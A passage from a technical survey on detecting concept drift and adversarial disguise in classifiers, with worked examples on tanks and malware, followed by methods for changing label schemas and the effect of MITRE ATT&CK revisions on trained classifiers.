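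Both methods need to know which predictions were wrong. In the scikit-multiflow library, ADWIN receives a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each mistake (*skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*). Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) consider such monitors of limited use against malware, because true labels usually arrive late (*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*). ADWIN can also track a number that needs no labels, such as the share of inputs a classifier flags, but then it no longer measures errors.

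### Comparing two windows of inputs

Without labels, a drift detector can test whether recent inputs come from the same distribution as those in a reference window. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure for this. In words, its square is

MMD² = average similarity of two old inputs + average similarity of two new inputs − 2 × average similarity of an old input and a new one

For n old inputs x and m new inputs z, the usual estimate is

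MMD² = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ)

The first two sums leave out pairs with i = j, since an input is always identical to itself. The similarity k(a, b) is often exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within each window. If it is also 0.6 between the windows, MMD² is 0. If it is 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

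Chance alone produces small differences, so the detector shuffles the inputs between the two windows many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Here it describes a whole window instead of a single program.

This measure changes little when a disguise is rare. If a fraction e of the inputs switches to a new distribution, the true MMD² is e² times its value if all of them switched. When 5% of the vehicles in a stream get striped paint, MMD² is 1/400 of its value for a complete change, and chance differences can easily hide it.

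A test that runs every day with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm about once every 20 days even if nothing changes. Newer methods limit false alarms by treating monitoring as a series of bets that the new data differ from the old. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues, so a large win is evidence of drift.

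*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies this idea to text and other unstructured data, where it is hard to decide in advance what to measure. For example, a monitor that checks only for white stripes would detect them quickly but might miss leaf-like swirls, while one that covers every paint pattern would be less sensitive to each. The method updates its estimate of what has changed as data arrive. It controls the average time until a false alarm, but this guarantee is only approximate unless the reference sample is large.

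### Estimating how common the targets are

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, look at the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. In their example, 0.1% of the patients in a pneumonia classifier's training data have the disease. The following January, the classifier predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the real rate.

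With two categories, the calculation needs only the classifier's recall and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If t is the share of targets in the stream, then

flagged share = recall × t + false-alarm rate × (1 − t)

and therefore

t = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a tank detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. When 10% of the vehicles are tanks, it flags 18% of all vehicles (0.09 + 0.09). If the flagged share rises to 34%, the formula gives (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8, so tanks now make up 30% of the vehicles. With more categories, the formula becomes a set of linear equations based on the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each true category.

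The method requires that each category look the same as before, that the training data include every category that now occurs, and that the equations have a single solution. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the mix of predicted labels changes if and only if the mix of true categories does. The classifier can be inaccurate, but a poor one magnifies small errors. With a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate of the true share by ten points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) contains a similar warning about small errors in the confusion matrix.

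Camouflage violates the first requirement. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) extends the method but keeps that requirement. Suppose tanks rise from 10% to 30% of the vehicles while nets cut recall from 0.9 to 0.5. The detector then flags 22% of the vehicles, of which 15 points are tanks and 7 are false alarms. The formula still uses the old recall, so it estimates that only 15% of the vehicles are tanks. The army knows that something has changed but believes there are half as many tanks as there are.

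If the number of tanks triples but recall falls to about 0.37, the flagged share stays at 18%, and neither the estimate nor any test on the predicted labels shows a change. If the number of tanks stays the same and recall falls to 0.5, the flagged share drops to 14% and the estimate to 5%, so the army would conclude that half of the tanks had left.

### Drift that cancels out within a window

Hinder and colleagues studied drift detectors that compare pairs of windows, as most detectors do. These detectors compare the overall mixture of data in each window and ignore the order in which the data arrived.

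Suppose a monitor compares the last seven days of pictures with the previous seven, and the tank crews put up nets on the same three days every week. Any seven consecutive days include three with nets and four without. Both windows contain the same mixture, so even a perfect test finds no difference, although the tanks' appearance changes twice a week.

More generally, suppose that the data at time t are a mixture of two distributions, P and Q:

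data at time t = f(t) × P + [1 − f(t)] × Q

In the example, P is pictures without nets and Q is pictures with them, so f switches between 1 and 0. The theorem implies that the drift escapes exactly when the average of f is the same in both windows of every pair that the detector compares. This assumes unlimited data, so the failure has nothing to do with small samples. What escapes depends on the reference window:

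| Reference window | Drift that escapes |
|---|---|
| The period just before the recent window, with the same length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| A fixed period at the start | Any such pattern after the reference period, if its average equals the reference period's |
| Everything seen so far | Any change during the first reference period, if the mixture then stays constant at that period's average |

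Replacing MMD with a more sensitive test does not help, because the windows do not differ. Detectors that process data in chunks are even easier to evade, since any change can go undetected inside a chunk.

The conditions also limit the attack. The crews' first week of nets would raise an alarm, because the earlier window would contain no nets. Once both windows lie inside the alternating period, the alarms stop, even though the crews keep putting nets up and taking them down. To evade a fixed reference window from the start, the crews would have to use nets part of the time while the army was still collecting its reference pictures. Hinder and colleagues also prove that in a stream of limited length, swings that grow steadily from one period to the next can go undetected by two sliding windows, so the crews could start with a small alternation and increase it.

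They tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points, using the MMD test and a recent window of 100 points. They combined five kinds of drifting stream with five window arrangements and ran each of the 25 combinations 500 times. The detector missed the drift in 10 combinations. In about nine out of ten runs of these 10, the lowest p-value in the stream was at least 0.22, well above any usual alarm threshold. The results matched the theory in all but one combination.

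Small changes to the windows affected whether a detector caught a repeating stream. A detector with a fixed reference window of 100 points missed one such stream, but a detector with a reference window of 150 points caught it. A defender can therefore run several detectors with different windows. To escape both a seven-day and a ten-day pair of sliding windows, a pattern has to repeat every seven days and every ten days, which in a long stream means that it repeats daily. Detectors that search for any change inside a single window are not vulnerable to this kind of repetition.

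Some detectors also miss changes in how features occur together, because they test each feature separately. Suppose that in both months, half of all vehicles have a canvas roof and half leave track marks. If no vehicle had both features last month and half have both this month, these detectors find no change, because each feature is as common as before.

Hinder and colleagues also use the blind spot to reduce false alarms. Pressure in a water network follows daily and weekly cycles in demand, which can set off a leak detector when there is no leak. Their detector picked up the weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly the leak when it used one-week windows. One-week windows would also help a thief who drew water every Saturday, because filtering out a harmless cycle also filters out an attack that follows it.

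The researchers caution that their evasive streams may be numerically unstable. The streams also work only if the attacker knows the exact windows, which an army or a security company can keep secret or vary at random.

### False data that imitates drift

An attacker can also trigger drift alarms on purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk describe three kinds of damage from false data that imitates drift. Such data can make a classifier adapt to a change that never happened, slow its adaptation to a real change, or use up the labelling budget. Experts may recognise the false inputs, but only after spending time on them.

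The researchers tested two attacks on 12 data streams, including streams that recorded network break-ins and attacks by hijacked household devices. The simpler attack mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. The other inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples, with each group made to look like a coherent new pattern. The researchers paired a decision tree with each of five existing drift detectors, which mostly track errors. Under the heaviest attacks with artificial groups, the tree did worse than random guessing because it had adapted to the false data.

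Korycki and Krawczyk's detector, RRBM-DD, is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data and monitors its reconstruction errors for a change in trend. It limits the influence of extreme examples during training and switches off inputs that look corrupted. It ranked first for robustness on every stream. On the network break-ins, it scored 0.76 against the artificial groups, compared with 0.47 for the next best detector. The ranking is more reliable than the exact values, because the printed formula would make this score a measure of loss, while higher is better in the tables.

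RRBM-DD also uses labels, although it still ranked first when the researchers labelled only 5% to 30% of the examples. The researchers also did not design the attacks to fool it. A more basic problem is that it treats only false drift as malicious, while in camouflage and malware the real drift is malicious too. Like the artificial groups in this experiment, the first striped trucks were a small, coherent group that differed from anything in the training data, so a detector that learns to ignore such groups might also ignore the trucks.

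### Retraining only after an alarm

If alarms are reliable, a defender can save work by retraining only when one sounds. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested this on 23,190 Android malware samples from five families. They sorted each family's samples by time and split them into batches of 50. In each batch, a classifier could train on 30 samples and then had to distinguish the other 20 from samples of a second family.

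Three methods decided when to retrain, none of which used labels to raise the alarm:

- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of a batch. It raises an alarm if the ratio of samples outside to samples inside changes too much in the next batch.
- K-means sorts two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how well separated they are. It raises an alarm if the separation changes too much when the pair moves forward by one batch.
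- MMD compares each batch with the one before.

The table shows the results for a small neural network, averaged over 20 pairings of families:

| When the classifier is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | 0% |
| After a one-class SVM alarm | 94.9% | about 65% |
| After a k-means alarm | 94.8% | about 58% |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | about 69% |

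With the one-class SVM, the classifier kept most of the benefit of constant retraining for about a third of the work. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test samples, which they say gives an upper bound on performance, and chose the alarm thresholds after seeing the trade-offs between accuracy and retraining. They also didn't compare the alarms with a fixed schedule that required the same amount of work, such as retraining at every third batch, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

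Each retraining still needs labels. The alarms reduce how often analysts have to supply them, but one batch in three raised an alarm, so labeling would still be routine work. The test also included no harmless apps, whose ordinary updates might cause many more alarms.

Kalný and colleagues looked for drift in the classifier's rules. They trained a small decision tree for each two-month window of Windows malware from the six largest families in the EMBER2024 dataset. A tree can be written as a list of if-then rules, so they could measure how much the importance of each feature changed from one window to the next. An analyst can see from these changes which features have gained or lost importance, but can't see this from an MMD value.

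The method was weak at warning of lower accuracy. For trees that distinguished one malware family from another, its best measure had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy in the next window, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 depending on the family. For trees that distinguished malware from harmless programs, one measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so the same rise in the measure would have suggested higher accuracy for one and lower accuracy for the other. With two-week windows, the best average correlation was only 0.11.

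Transcendent's refusal rate, tested in the same way, had an average correlation of 0.23, but it did much better than the rules on some pairs of families. Kalný and colleagues suggest combining the refusal rate with the rules. All these correlations come from a small number of windows, and the researchers picked the best measure from many. Training a new tree for each window also requires labels, so the method can't replace labeling.

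### Telling harmful change from harmless change

Many alarms are of little use because the change they detect does no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four datasets, including hospital readmissions and bank marketing, on which accuracy fell by less than the paper's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. Five standard shift detectors still separated the new data from the old with scores of at least 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method also raised alarms on all four datasets for at least one of the two models it was paired with.

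Sethi and Kantardzic note that their own earlier drift detector, MD3, also treats an attack and an unrelated change alike.

Several newer methods are meant to estimate the loss of accuracy directly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the simplest, which measures accuracy on old labelled examples after reweighting them, as in the correction for covariate shift. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of summer pictures and 60% of snowy ones. If snowy pictures rise from 5% to 50% of the stream, its expected accuracy falls from about 93% to 78%.

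According to the same paper, methods of this kind commonly assume that p(y|x) stays the same. A tank fitted with a canvas body to look like a truck breaks this assumption, and the estimate stays high while the detector fails.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls a shift harmful if the classifier's error is higher on the new data than on the old. The paper reports 30–70% better results than earlier methods, both in estimating the error on new data and in detecting harmful shifts.

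Old labels can also be a biased sample, for example if analysts checked only the places where an alarm sounded. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this bias and covariate shift together. On intensive-care records, their estimates followed the true error more closely than methods that correct for only one. Ulichney and Coston assume that the decision to label a case depended only on recorded features. Corrections like this normally also need some labels for every kind of case, including cases with no alarm.

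*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes Detectron, a 2023 method that trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on new, unlabelled inputs. If the second model disagrees much more often than it would on familiar data, Detectron reports a harmful shift. Frequent disagreement suggests that the training data don't settle the correct labels for these inputs, so the deployed model may well be wrong. The method needs very little data, and the paper tests it with as few as 10 new patients. But Detectron is designed for covariate shift. If a disguised tank looks exactly like an ordinary truck, the second model is no more likely to disagree with the label "truck" than it was before.

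Other methods still require some new labels but are designed to need fewer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm when a model's average error rises too far above its original level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. "Prediction-powered" methods use another model to label most of the data and a few true labels to correct the result. Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 8% over the whole stream. On a small sample that analysts have checked, that model's labels imply 6%, but the true rate is 10%. Adding the 4-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 12% for the stream. The correction is valid only if the checked sample is representative.

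*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a method that also limits false alarms, with very few assumptions about the shift. Because it assumes so little, it can guarantee little about how the model will perform next. The paper suggests that stronger guarantees would require limits on where a shift comes from or how fast it grows, but an adversary has no reason to respect such limits.

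Having experts label a random sample can reveal a disguise that leaves no trace in the inputs or the predictions, as long as the experts can recognise it. The rarer the targets are, the more items they have to label. A sample with 20 real targets is usually enough to distinguish a detector with a recall of 0.9, which should find about 18 of them, from one whose recall has fallen to 0.5, which should find about 10. If 10% of new apps are malware, analysts need to label about 200 apps to get 20 targets, which takes two and a half days at 80 apps a day. If only 1% are malware, they need to label about 2,000 apps, which takes 25 days.

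## Changing the label schema of a trained classifier

New labels repair a classifier only if its schema has the right categories. Suppose an analyst checks a detector's "tank" alarms and finds that some of the tanks are inflatable decoys. If the analyst confirms the label, the army will waste missiles on decoys, and if the analyst rejects it, the detector will learn to ignore things that look like tanks. The army can instead give decoys their own category, but its thousands of existing pictures are labelled under the old schema, and its detector has only one output for both real tanks and decoys.

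*Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak et al., 2022) studied how to train a classifier on a new schema when most of the labels follow the old one. It found that the old labels remain very useful if the developers know how the old categories relate to the new ones.

### Five edits to a schema

| Edit | Example | What happens to the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Hovercraft" joins the schema | Labels for other categories stay correct, but hovercraft in old pictures are unlabelled and count as background |
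| Split | "Tank" becomes "real tank" and "decoy tank" | Every "tank" label is still true but leaves open which kind it is |
| Merge | "Truck" and "bus" become "wheeled vehicle" | All survive, and a program can rename them |
| Redefine | "Aircraft" now covers only airworthy machines | Someone has to check every "aircraft" label |
| Retire | "Horse-drawn cart" leaves the schema | The labels are no longer needed, but the pictures can serve as background |

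Adding a category can also split an existing one. Lin and colleagues point out that many datasets have a catch-all background category, and that a new category often covers part of it. Mapillary, a collection of street pictures for self-driving cars, had such a category in its 2017 schema. The 2021 schema divided it into traffic islands, temporary barriers and other categories. The same revision also merged some categories, so one revision can involve several kinds of edit.

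### Relabelling old pictures or labelling new ones

Lin and colleagues divide the time a classifier is in use into periods. At the start of each period the schema becomes finer, and the developers can label a fixed number of pictures. They can relabel old pictures with the new categories, or label new pictures and leave the old ones as they are. Among datasets for self-driving cars, Mapillary's builders relabelled their old pictures, while Argoverse's builders labelled new ones.

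If the developers can label 50,000 pictures per period, relabelling the old pictures gives them 50,000 with fine labels. Labelling new pictures instead gives them 100,000 in total, but half have only coarse labels.

The researchers compared the two choices on three datasets. In CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs, 20 broad categories become 100 narrower ones. In iNaturalist, which shows plants, animals and other living things, 123 biological orders become 810 species. In Mapillary, where the model labels every pixel of a street scene, 66 categories become 116.

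### How an old "tank" label trains the new model

The new detector has outputs for real tanks, decoy tanks, trucks and aircraft. When a new picture has a fine label, training uses the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. An old picture labelled "tank" shows either a real tank or a decoy, so the model's probabilities for those two should add up to nearly 1. The loss is therefore

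loss = −log(p_real + p_decoy)

Suppose the model gives an old tank picture the probabilities in the first row below. The two tank probabilities add up to 50%, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. A training step then changes each tank score in proportion to

p_real / (p_real + p_decoy) − p_real, and likewise for the decoy

This is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for real tanks and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for decoys. The scores for trucks and aircraft fall in proportion to their probabilities, 0.45 and 0.05. If the scores change by exactly these amounts, softmax gives the second row.

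| | Real tank | Decoy tank | Truck | Aircraft | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 30% | 20% | 45% | 5% | 0.69 |
| After the step | 41% | 25% | 29% | 5% | 0.42 |

The model has learned that the object is probably a tank rather than a truck, but it has learned nothing reliable about whether the tank is real, because swapping the probabilities for real and fake tanks would leave the loss unchanged. It can learn that difference only from the new fine labels.

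The old label still slightly changes the split between real tanks and decoys. Real tanks had 60% of the combined tank probability before the step and have 62% after it. Over many steps, the old pictures reinforce whichever kind of tank the model already gives more probability. If the first fine labels include very few decoys, the old pictures may make the model even more likely to classify every tank as real.

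The method also works for an added category. If old pictures may contain unlabelled hovercraft, the loss for a region labelled "background" becomes −log(p_background + p_hovercraft). The developers must know which new categories an old label could stand for. If annotators recognised some decoys in the old pictures and left them unlabelled, the sum for "background" must also include the probability of a decoy.

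If an army knows that the enemy had no decoys when the old pictures were taken, it could relabel every old tank as real without reviewing the pictures. But nearly all the real tanks would then come from old pictures and all the decoys from new ones, so the detector could learn to tell old pictures from new ones rather than real tanks from decoys. TESSERACT's second rule guards against the same problem in malware tests.

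### How much the old labels are worth

The table shows results for iNaturalist. Accuracy is the average over the 810 species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training for the new schema | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New pictures only, from scratch | 65.7% |
| New pictures only, starting from the old model | 73.6% |
| Plus old pictures with guessed species, ignoring their old labels | 79.6% |
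| Plus old pictures, with a separate set of outputs for the old categories | 83.0% |
| Plus old pictures, with summed probabilities | 83.6% |
| Plus old pictures, with summed probabilities and checked guesses | 84.3% |
| All pictures labelled by species, at twice the labelling cost | 84.5% |

With the best method, the old labels were worth almost as much as a complete set of new ones.

The guesses for the old pictures come from a model trained on the new fine labels. Lin and colleagues check each guess against the old label using one of two methods. In the tank example, the model's top guess was "truck", which contradicts the old label "tank". The first method discards the guess. The second sets the truck and aircraft probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, which gives 60% real tank and 40% decoy. The best result in the table used the second method.

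Relabelling the old pictures scored 71.3% when training started from the old model, only slightly less than the 73.6% for labelling new ones. On CIFAR-100 the two results were about half a point apart. Labelling new pictures therefore helps mainly because the old ones remain available as extra training data.

On Mapillary the gains were much smaller. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. It was 30.4 when training used only new pictures and 31.4 with the best method, and complete relabelling would have given 31.7. Merged categories are part of the reason, because the summed probabilities assume that each new category comes from a single old one. In a larger test with 9,000 pictures per period, relabelling the old pictures scored 35.0 and labelling new ones scored 34.1. Adding the old pictures to the new ones, with their coarse labels and the model's guesses,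 raised the 34.1 to 35.7. The researchers ran each Mapillary experiment only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should always label new data, but they assume that an old picture takes as much work to label as a new one. They justify this by saying that dataset builders usually relabel from scratch to avoid carrying over old mistakes. The assumption is less plausible when only one category splits. If an army has 10,000 labelled vehicles, 1,000 of them tanks, relabelling the tanks takes 1,000 decisions. Annotators would have to label 10,000 vehicles to get another 1,000 tanks from new pictures with the same mixture.

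The study also assumes that the pictures don't change between periods. They do change when there is an adversary, and this favours new pictures because they show the decoys now in use. In either case, the army needs some test pictures with fine labels, because it can't use a test set labelled only "tank" to check whether the detector recognises decoys.

Later work has studied schema changes together with forgetting. *CLEO* (2024), a study of pixel labelling for self-driving cars, finds that existing methods for adding categories don't adapt well when old categories change too. It offers a first method designed for both.

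### Finding candidates for new categories

Someone has to notice that a category is missing before anyone can add it. In open-world object detection, a task that Joseph and co-workers introduced in 2021, the detector helps with this. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) applies the task to pictures from above. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The detector finds objects from the known categories and labels other objects "unknown".
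2. A person looks at the unknown objects and labels those that belong to new categories of interest.
3. The developers add these categories and examples to the training set and update the detector.

To keep the detector from treating unknown objects as background, Joseph and co-workers used the component that proposes regions and scores how likely each is to contain an object. They trained the detector to classify high-scoring regions that had no label as "unknown". This could help it detect some of the objects that got no usable box in the *FindMeIfYouCan* experiment.

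*REAL-OW* (2026) describes the standard tests, which use everyday photographs. The detector learns 80 categories in four steps of 20, and objects from categories it has not yet learned serve as the unknowns. Unknown recall is the share of these unknown objects that the detector finds. Other scores measure how often it confuses known and unknown objects.

Unknown recall doesn't penalise false alarms, so a detector that marked every rock and shed as unknown could score well and still overwhelm the people who check its output. The test can also be too easy if the network's earlier training included labelled pictures of the supposedly unknown categories. REAL-OW avoids this by starting from a network trained on unlabelled pictures.

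Novel category discovery sorts unlabelled pictures into groups. The network first learns from the known categories which differences matter, for example that a change of shape usually means a different vehicle while a change of shadow doesn't. It then uses those features to group the unlabelled objects. If the army has 300 pictures of unknown craft on a river, the network might divide them into two groups, and an analyst could look at ten pictures from each and name the groups "hovercraft" and "landing craft". Many methods must be given the number of new categories or estimate it, and a wrong number can split one kind of craft into two groups or combine two kinds into one.

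Neither approach is well suited to finding decoys. A good inflatable tank looks like a tank, so an open-world detector will label it a tank instead of marking it as unknown. Grouping the tanks may not separate the decoys either, because the trained network gives all tanks similar features. The army is more likely to discover this category from another sensor, or from troops who reach the site.

### Forgetting old categories

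If developers train an existing detector only on examples of a new category, such as hovercraft, it tends to lose its ability to recognise old categories, such as tanks. This is called catastrophic forgetting. All categories share the same internal weights, so adjusting the weights for hovercraft also changes the scores for tanks, and the new training set has no labelled tanks to correct the change.

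Object detectors can also forget old categories because of missing labels. In the standard open-world tests, the new training pictures have labels only for the new categories. If tanks are an old category and hovercraft a new one, a tank in a picture of a hovercraft counts as background, and training penalises the detector for finding it.

The usual remedy is rehearsal, in which developers keep some old examples and mix them into the new training data. Joseph and co-workers kept a small, balanced set for each category and trained on it after every step. A small set protects the typical members of a category better than the rare ones. If one tank in 100 has snow on it, a random set of 50 tanks will contain no snowy ones about 60% of the time.

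Developers can't always keep old examples, for instance when secrecy rules forbid it. REAL-OW avoids rehearsal on old examples by using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Researchers commonly test such methods by training a detector on 19 of the 20 Pascal VOC categories, then training it on the last one and testing it on all 20.

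Lin and colleagues keep every old picture, since labels cost far more than storage. They also found that protecting old knowledge can limit accuracy on new labels. When they froze the old iNaturalist model and trained only a new final layer, accuracy on species was 50.8%, compared with 73.6% when they let all the weights change. The frozen features were good enough to tell orders apart, but not species. A detector that can tell tanks from trucks may likewise need new features to tell real tanks from decoys.

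Forgetting is especially risky against an adversary, who can return to an old method once the defender's model no longer recognises it.

### Detectors that take category names as text

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever objects an operator names, instead of using a fixed list of categories. Its developers train it on pictures paired with text so that a region of a picture and a phrase describing it get similar internal representations. The detector can then find regions that match each name the operator types. Changing the schema only requires editing the list of names. It takes no new labeled examples or retraining, so the detector loses nothing it had learned.

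*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 satellite and aircraft pictures containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The detectors had learned mostly from ground-level pictures and had no extra training on overhead ones.

The best detector, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects, and 31.3% of its detections were correct, for an F1 of 27.6%. The next best had an F1 of 12.5%, and the others scored below 8%. F1 also depended heavily on the source of the pictures, with 53% on one collection and 12% on another.

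Grounding DINO, which did well in the satellite benchmark after training on satellite pictures, found only 218 objects when it received all 80 names at once. When Tsourveloudis gave it only the names of the categories present in each picture, it found 2,650 objects, or 3,409 if it received the names one at a time. Adding "Aerial view of" before each name or trying synonyms brought no useful gain.

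Tsourveloudis concludes from this improvement that confusion between names is the main problem. The schema does invite confusion, since it contains both "vehicle" and "small car", but confusion can't explain most of the misses, because Grounding DINO still missed 96% of the objects when it was given the right names one at a time. The unfamiliar view from above is a more likely cause. The detector's confidence threshold may also have removed some correct boxes.

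An operator who doesn't know what is in a picture can't supply only the right names, so in practice they can't get the better results.

Detectors work better when trained on pictures similar to those they will be used on. *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) found that conventional detectors, trained on fixed categories, clearly beat open-vocabulary ones on two collections of disaster pictures, especially the one with mostly small objects seen from the air. Training the open-vocabulary detectors on that collection narrowed the gap, but it required labelled pictures, which typing in a category name was supposed to make unnecessary.

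A model can use names to tell two categories apart only if it has learned what distinguishes them. The schema in Tsourveloudis's test includes "working chimney" and "unworking chimney", which differ only in whether there is smoke. "Real tank" and "decoy tank" are probably harder to tell apart, because few captions in ordinary training data identify a tank as inflatable.

### ATT&CK, a schema that changes twice a year

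The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the ways attackers break into and misuse computer systems. Its tactics are attackers' aims, such as avoiding detection, and its techniques are ways to achieve them. Many techniques have sub-techniques. Security teams label alerts, detection rules and written reports with the catalogue's codes, so many classifiers use it as their label schema. According to MITRE's *Version History*, a new major version has come out every April and October since October 2023.

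The largest reorganisation introduced the sub-techniques. The July edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2020) describes how 266 techniques became 156 techniques with 272 sub-techniques. It includes all the edits that can happen to an existing category:

| Old technique | Edit | New label | What happens to old examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Moved | A sub-technique of Command and Scripting Interpreter | All survive under a new code |
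| New Service; Modify Existing Service | Merged | Windows Service | All survive |
| Scripting | Split | Unix Shell, Visual Basic, JavaScript/JScript and Python | Survive as coarse labels |
| API Hooking | Redefined | Credential API Hooking, which covers only the theft of credentials | Someone has to check each one |
| Hypervisor | Retired, for lack of real attacks that used it | None | No longer needed |

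MITRE sorted the examples in its own catalogue into the new categories, but other organisations had to convert their own. The security company Red Canary reported that the change took significant work but that the problems were manageable.

A mistake in the old-to-new mapping can mislabel a whole category. In the trial version of March 2020, MITRE replaced the technique Commonly Used Port with T1571, Non-Standard Port, which means almost the opposite. By July it had retired the old technique without a replacement. A team that converted its data automatically in the spring would have trained its classifier on wrong labels for every example of Commonly Used Port.

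In October 2020 MITRE also retired PRE-ATT&CK, a separate part of the catalogue, and replaced it with two new tactics, according to that month's edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2020).

### The two versions of 2026

Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK came out on 28 April 2026. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its biggest changes included splitting the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, for attackers who hide, and Defense Impairment, for attackers who disable security tools. MITRE calls a category "revoked" if another one replaces it and "deprecated" if none does. In version 19, MITRE revoked nine techniques for attacks on industrial control systems and listed each replacement in the notes.

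Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, shows that one release can require both easy and difficult edits. A program can update rules for the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques, which MITRE merged into a new technique, T1685. For rules that still carry the old tactic, a person has to decide whether the behaviour hides an attack or disables a defence. A few techniques have moved to other tactics.

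The new version also reuses the code TA0005, which used to mean Defense Evasion and now means Stealth. Elastic's software stores a copy of the code with every alert, and updating a rule doesn't change its past alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about disabled antivirus software along with new ones about hidden files. A classifier trained on all of these alerts would learn a category that matches neither definition.

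Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the main part of the catalogue, which covers company networks, up from 222 and 475 in April. The additions described in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) include prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads), data theft through AI agents, and the theft of app-specific passwords, which let attackers avoid a second login check. A classifier trained on version 19 has no output for any of these.

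The same release restored a technique for attacks on mobile phones last included in version 11. Developers who deleted their examples of the technique when MITRE retired it now have to collect them again.

### Classifiers trained on older ATT&CK labels

Bergeron and Robbins (2025) write in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools built on ATT&CK usually stay tied to the version that was current when they were developed. MITRE offers software that compares two versions and flags every label whose technique has changed, but a person still has to review the flagged labels.

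*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the description of a software flaw and suggests which techniques an attacker could use with it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trained it on 1,086 labelled flaws and tested it on another 121. The labels came from two collections that experts had made with different versions of ATT&CK. Nobody had converted them to a single version, so one technique could appear under two codes, such as T1562 and its successor.

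If some examples of a technique have its old code and others its new one, the classifier learns the technique as two categories, each with only some of the examples. This can remove the technique completely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's classifier leaves out any technique with fewer than five training examples, so it would leave out one with eight examples split evenly between the codes. During testing, a correct answer under the new code counts as an error if the expert's label has the old one.

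They repaired the labels by following MITRE's links from each revoked code to its replacement. This works when MITRE has moved or merged a technique. But the links don't show which of Scripting's four successors should replace a given label, or whether a technique's definition has changed while its code stayed the same.

Definitions change often. *ThreatPilot* (2024) reports that MITRE had modified 81.5% of techniques since 2022. Many of these edits may be minor, but there were enough differences that two experienced people checked the paper's old labels against the latest descriptions. They removed labels that no longer fitted and added missing ones. The dataset was small enough to check by hand, with 171 labelled techniques in 16 attack reports after these corrections.

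For larger collections, a language model might do the labelling. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried this for additional flaws, but the model's labels had an agreement of only about 0.39 with the experts'. Adding between 100 and 984 of these flaws to the training set did not reliably improve the classifier, and adding 984 made it worse on rare techniques. This result doesn't rule out using language models to convert old labels, because choosing between two successors of a known technique should be easier than labelling a flaw from scratch.

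Researchers can avoid the problem in a test by using a single version of the label schema. *Lev-3B* (2026) does this with 130 techniques and assigns every sub-technique to its parent. This makes the scores comparable, but they don't measure how well a model would perform under the next version.

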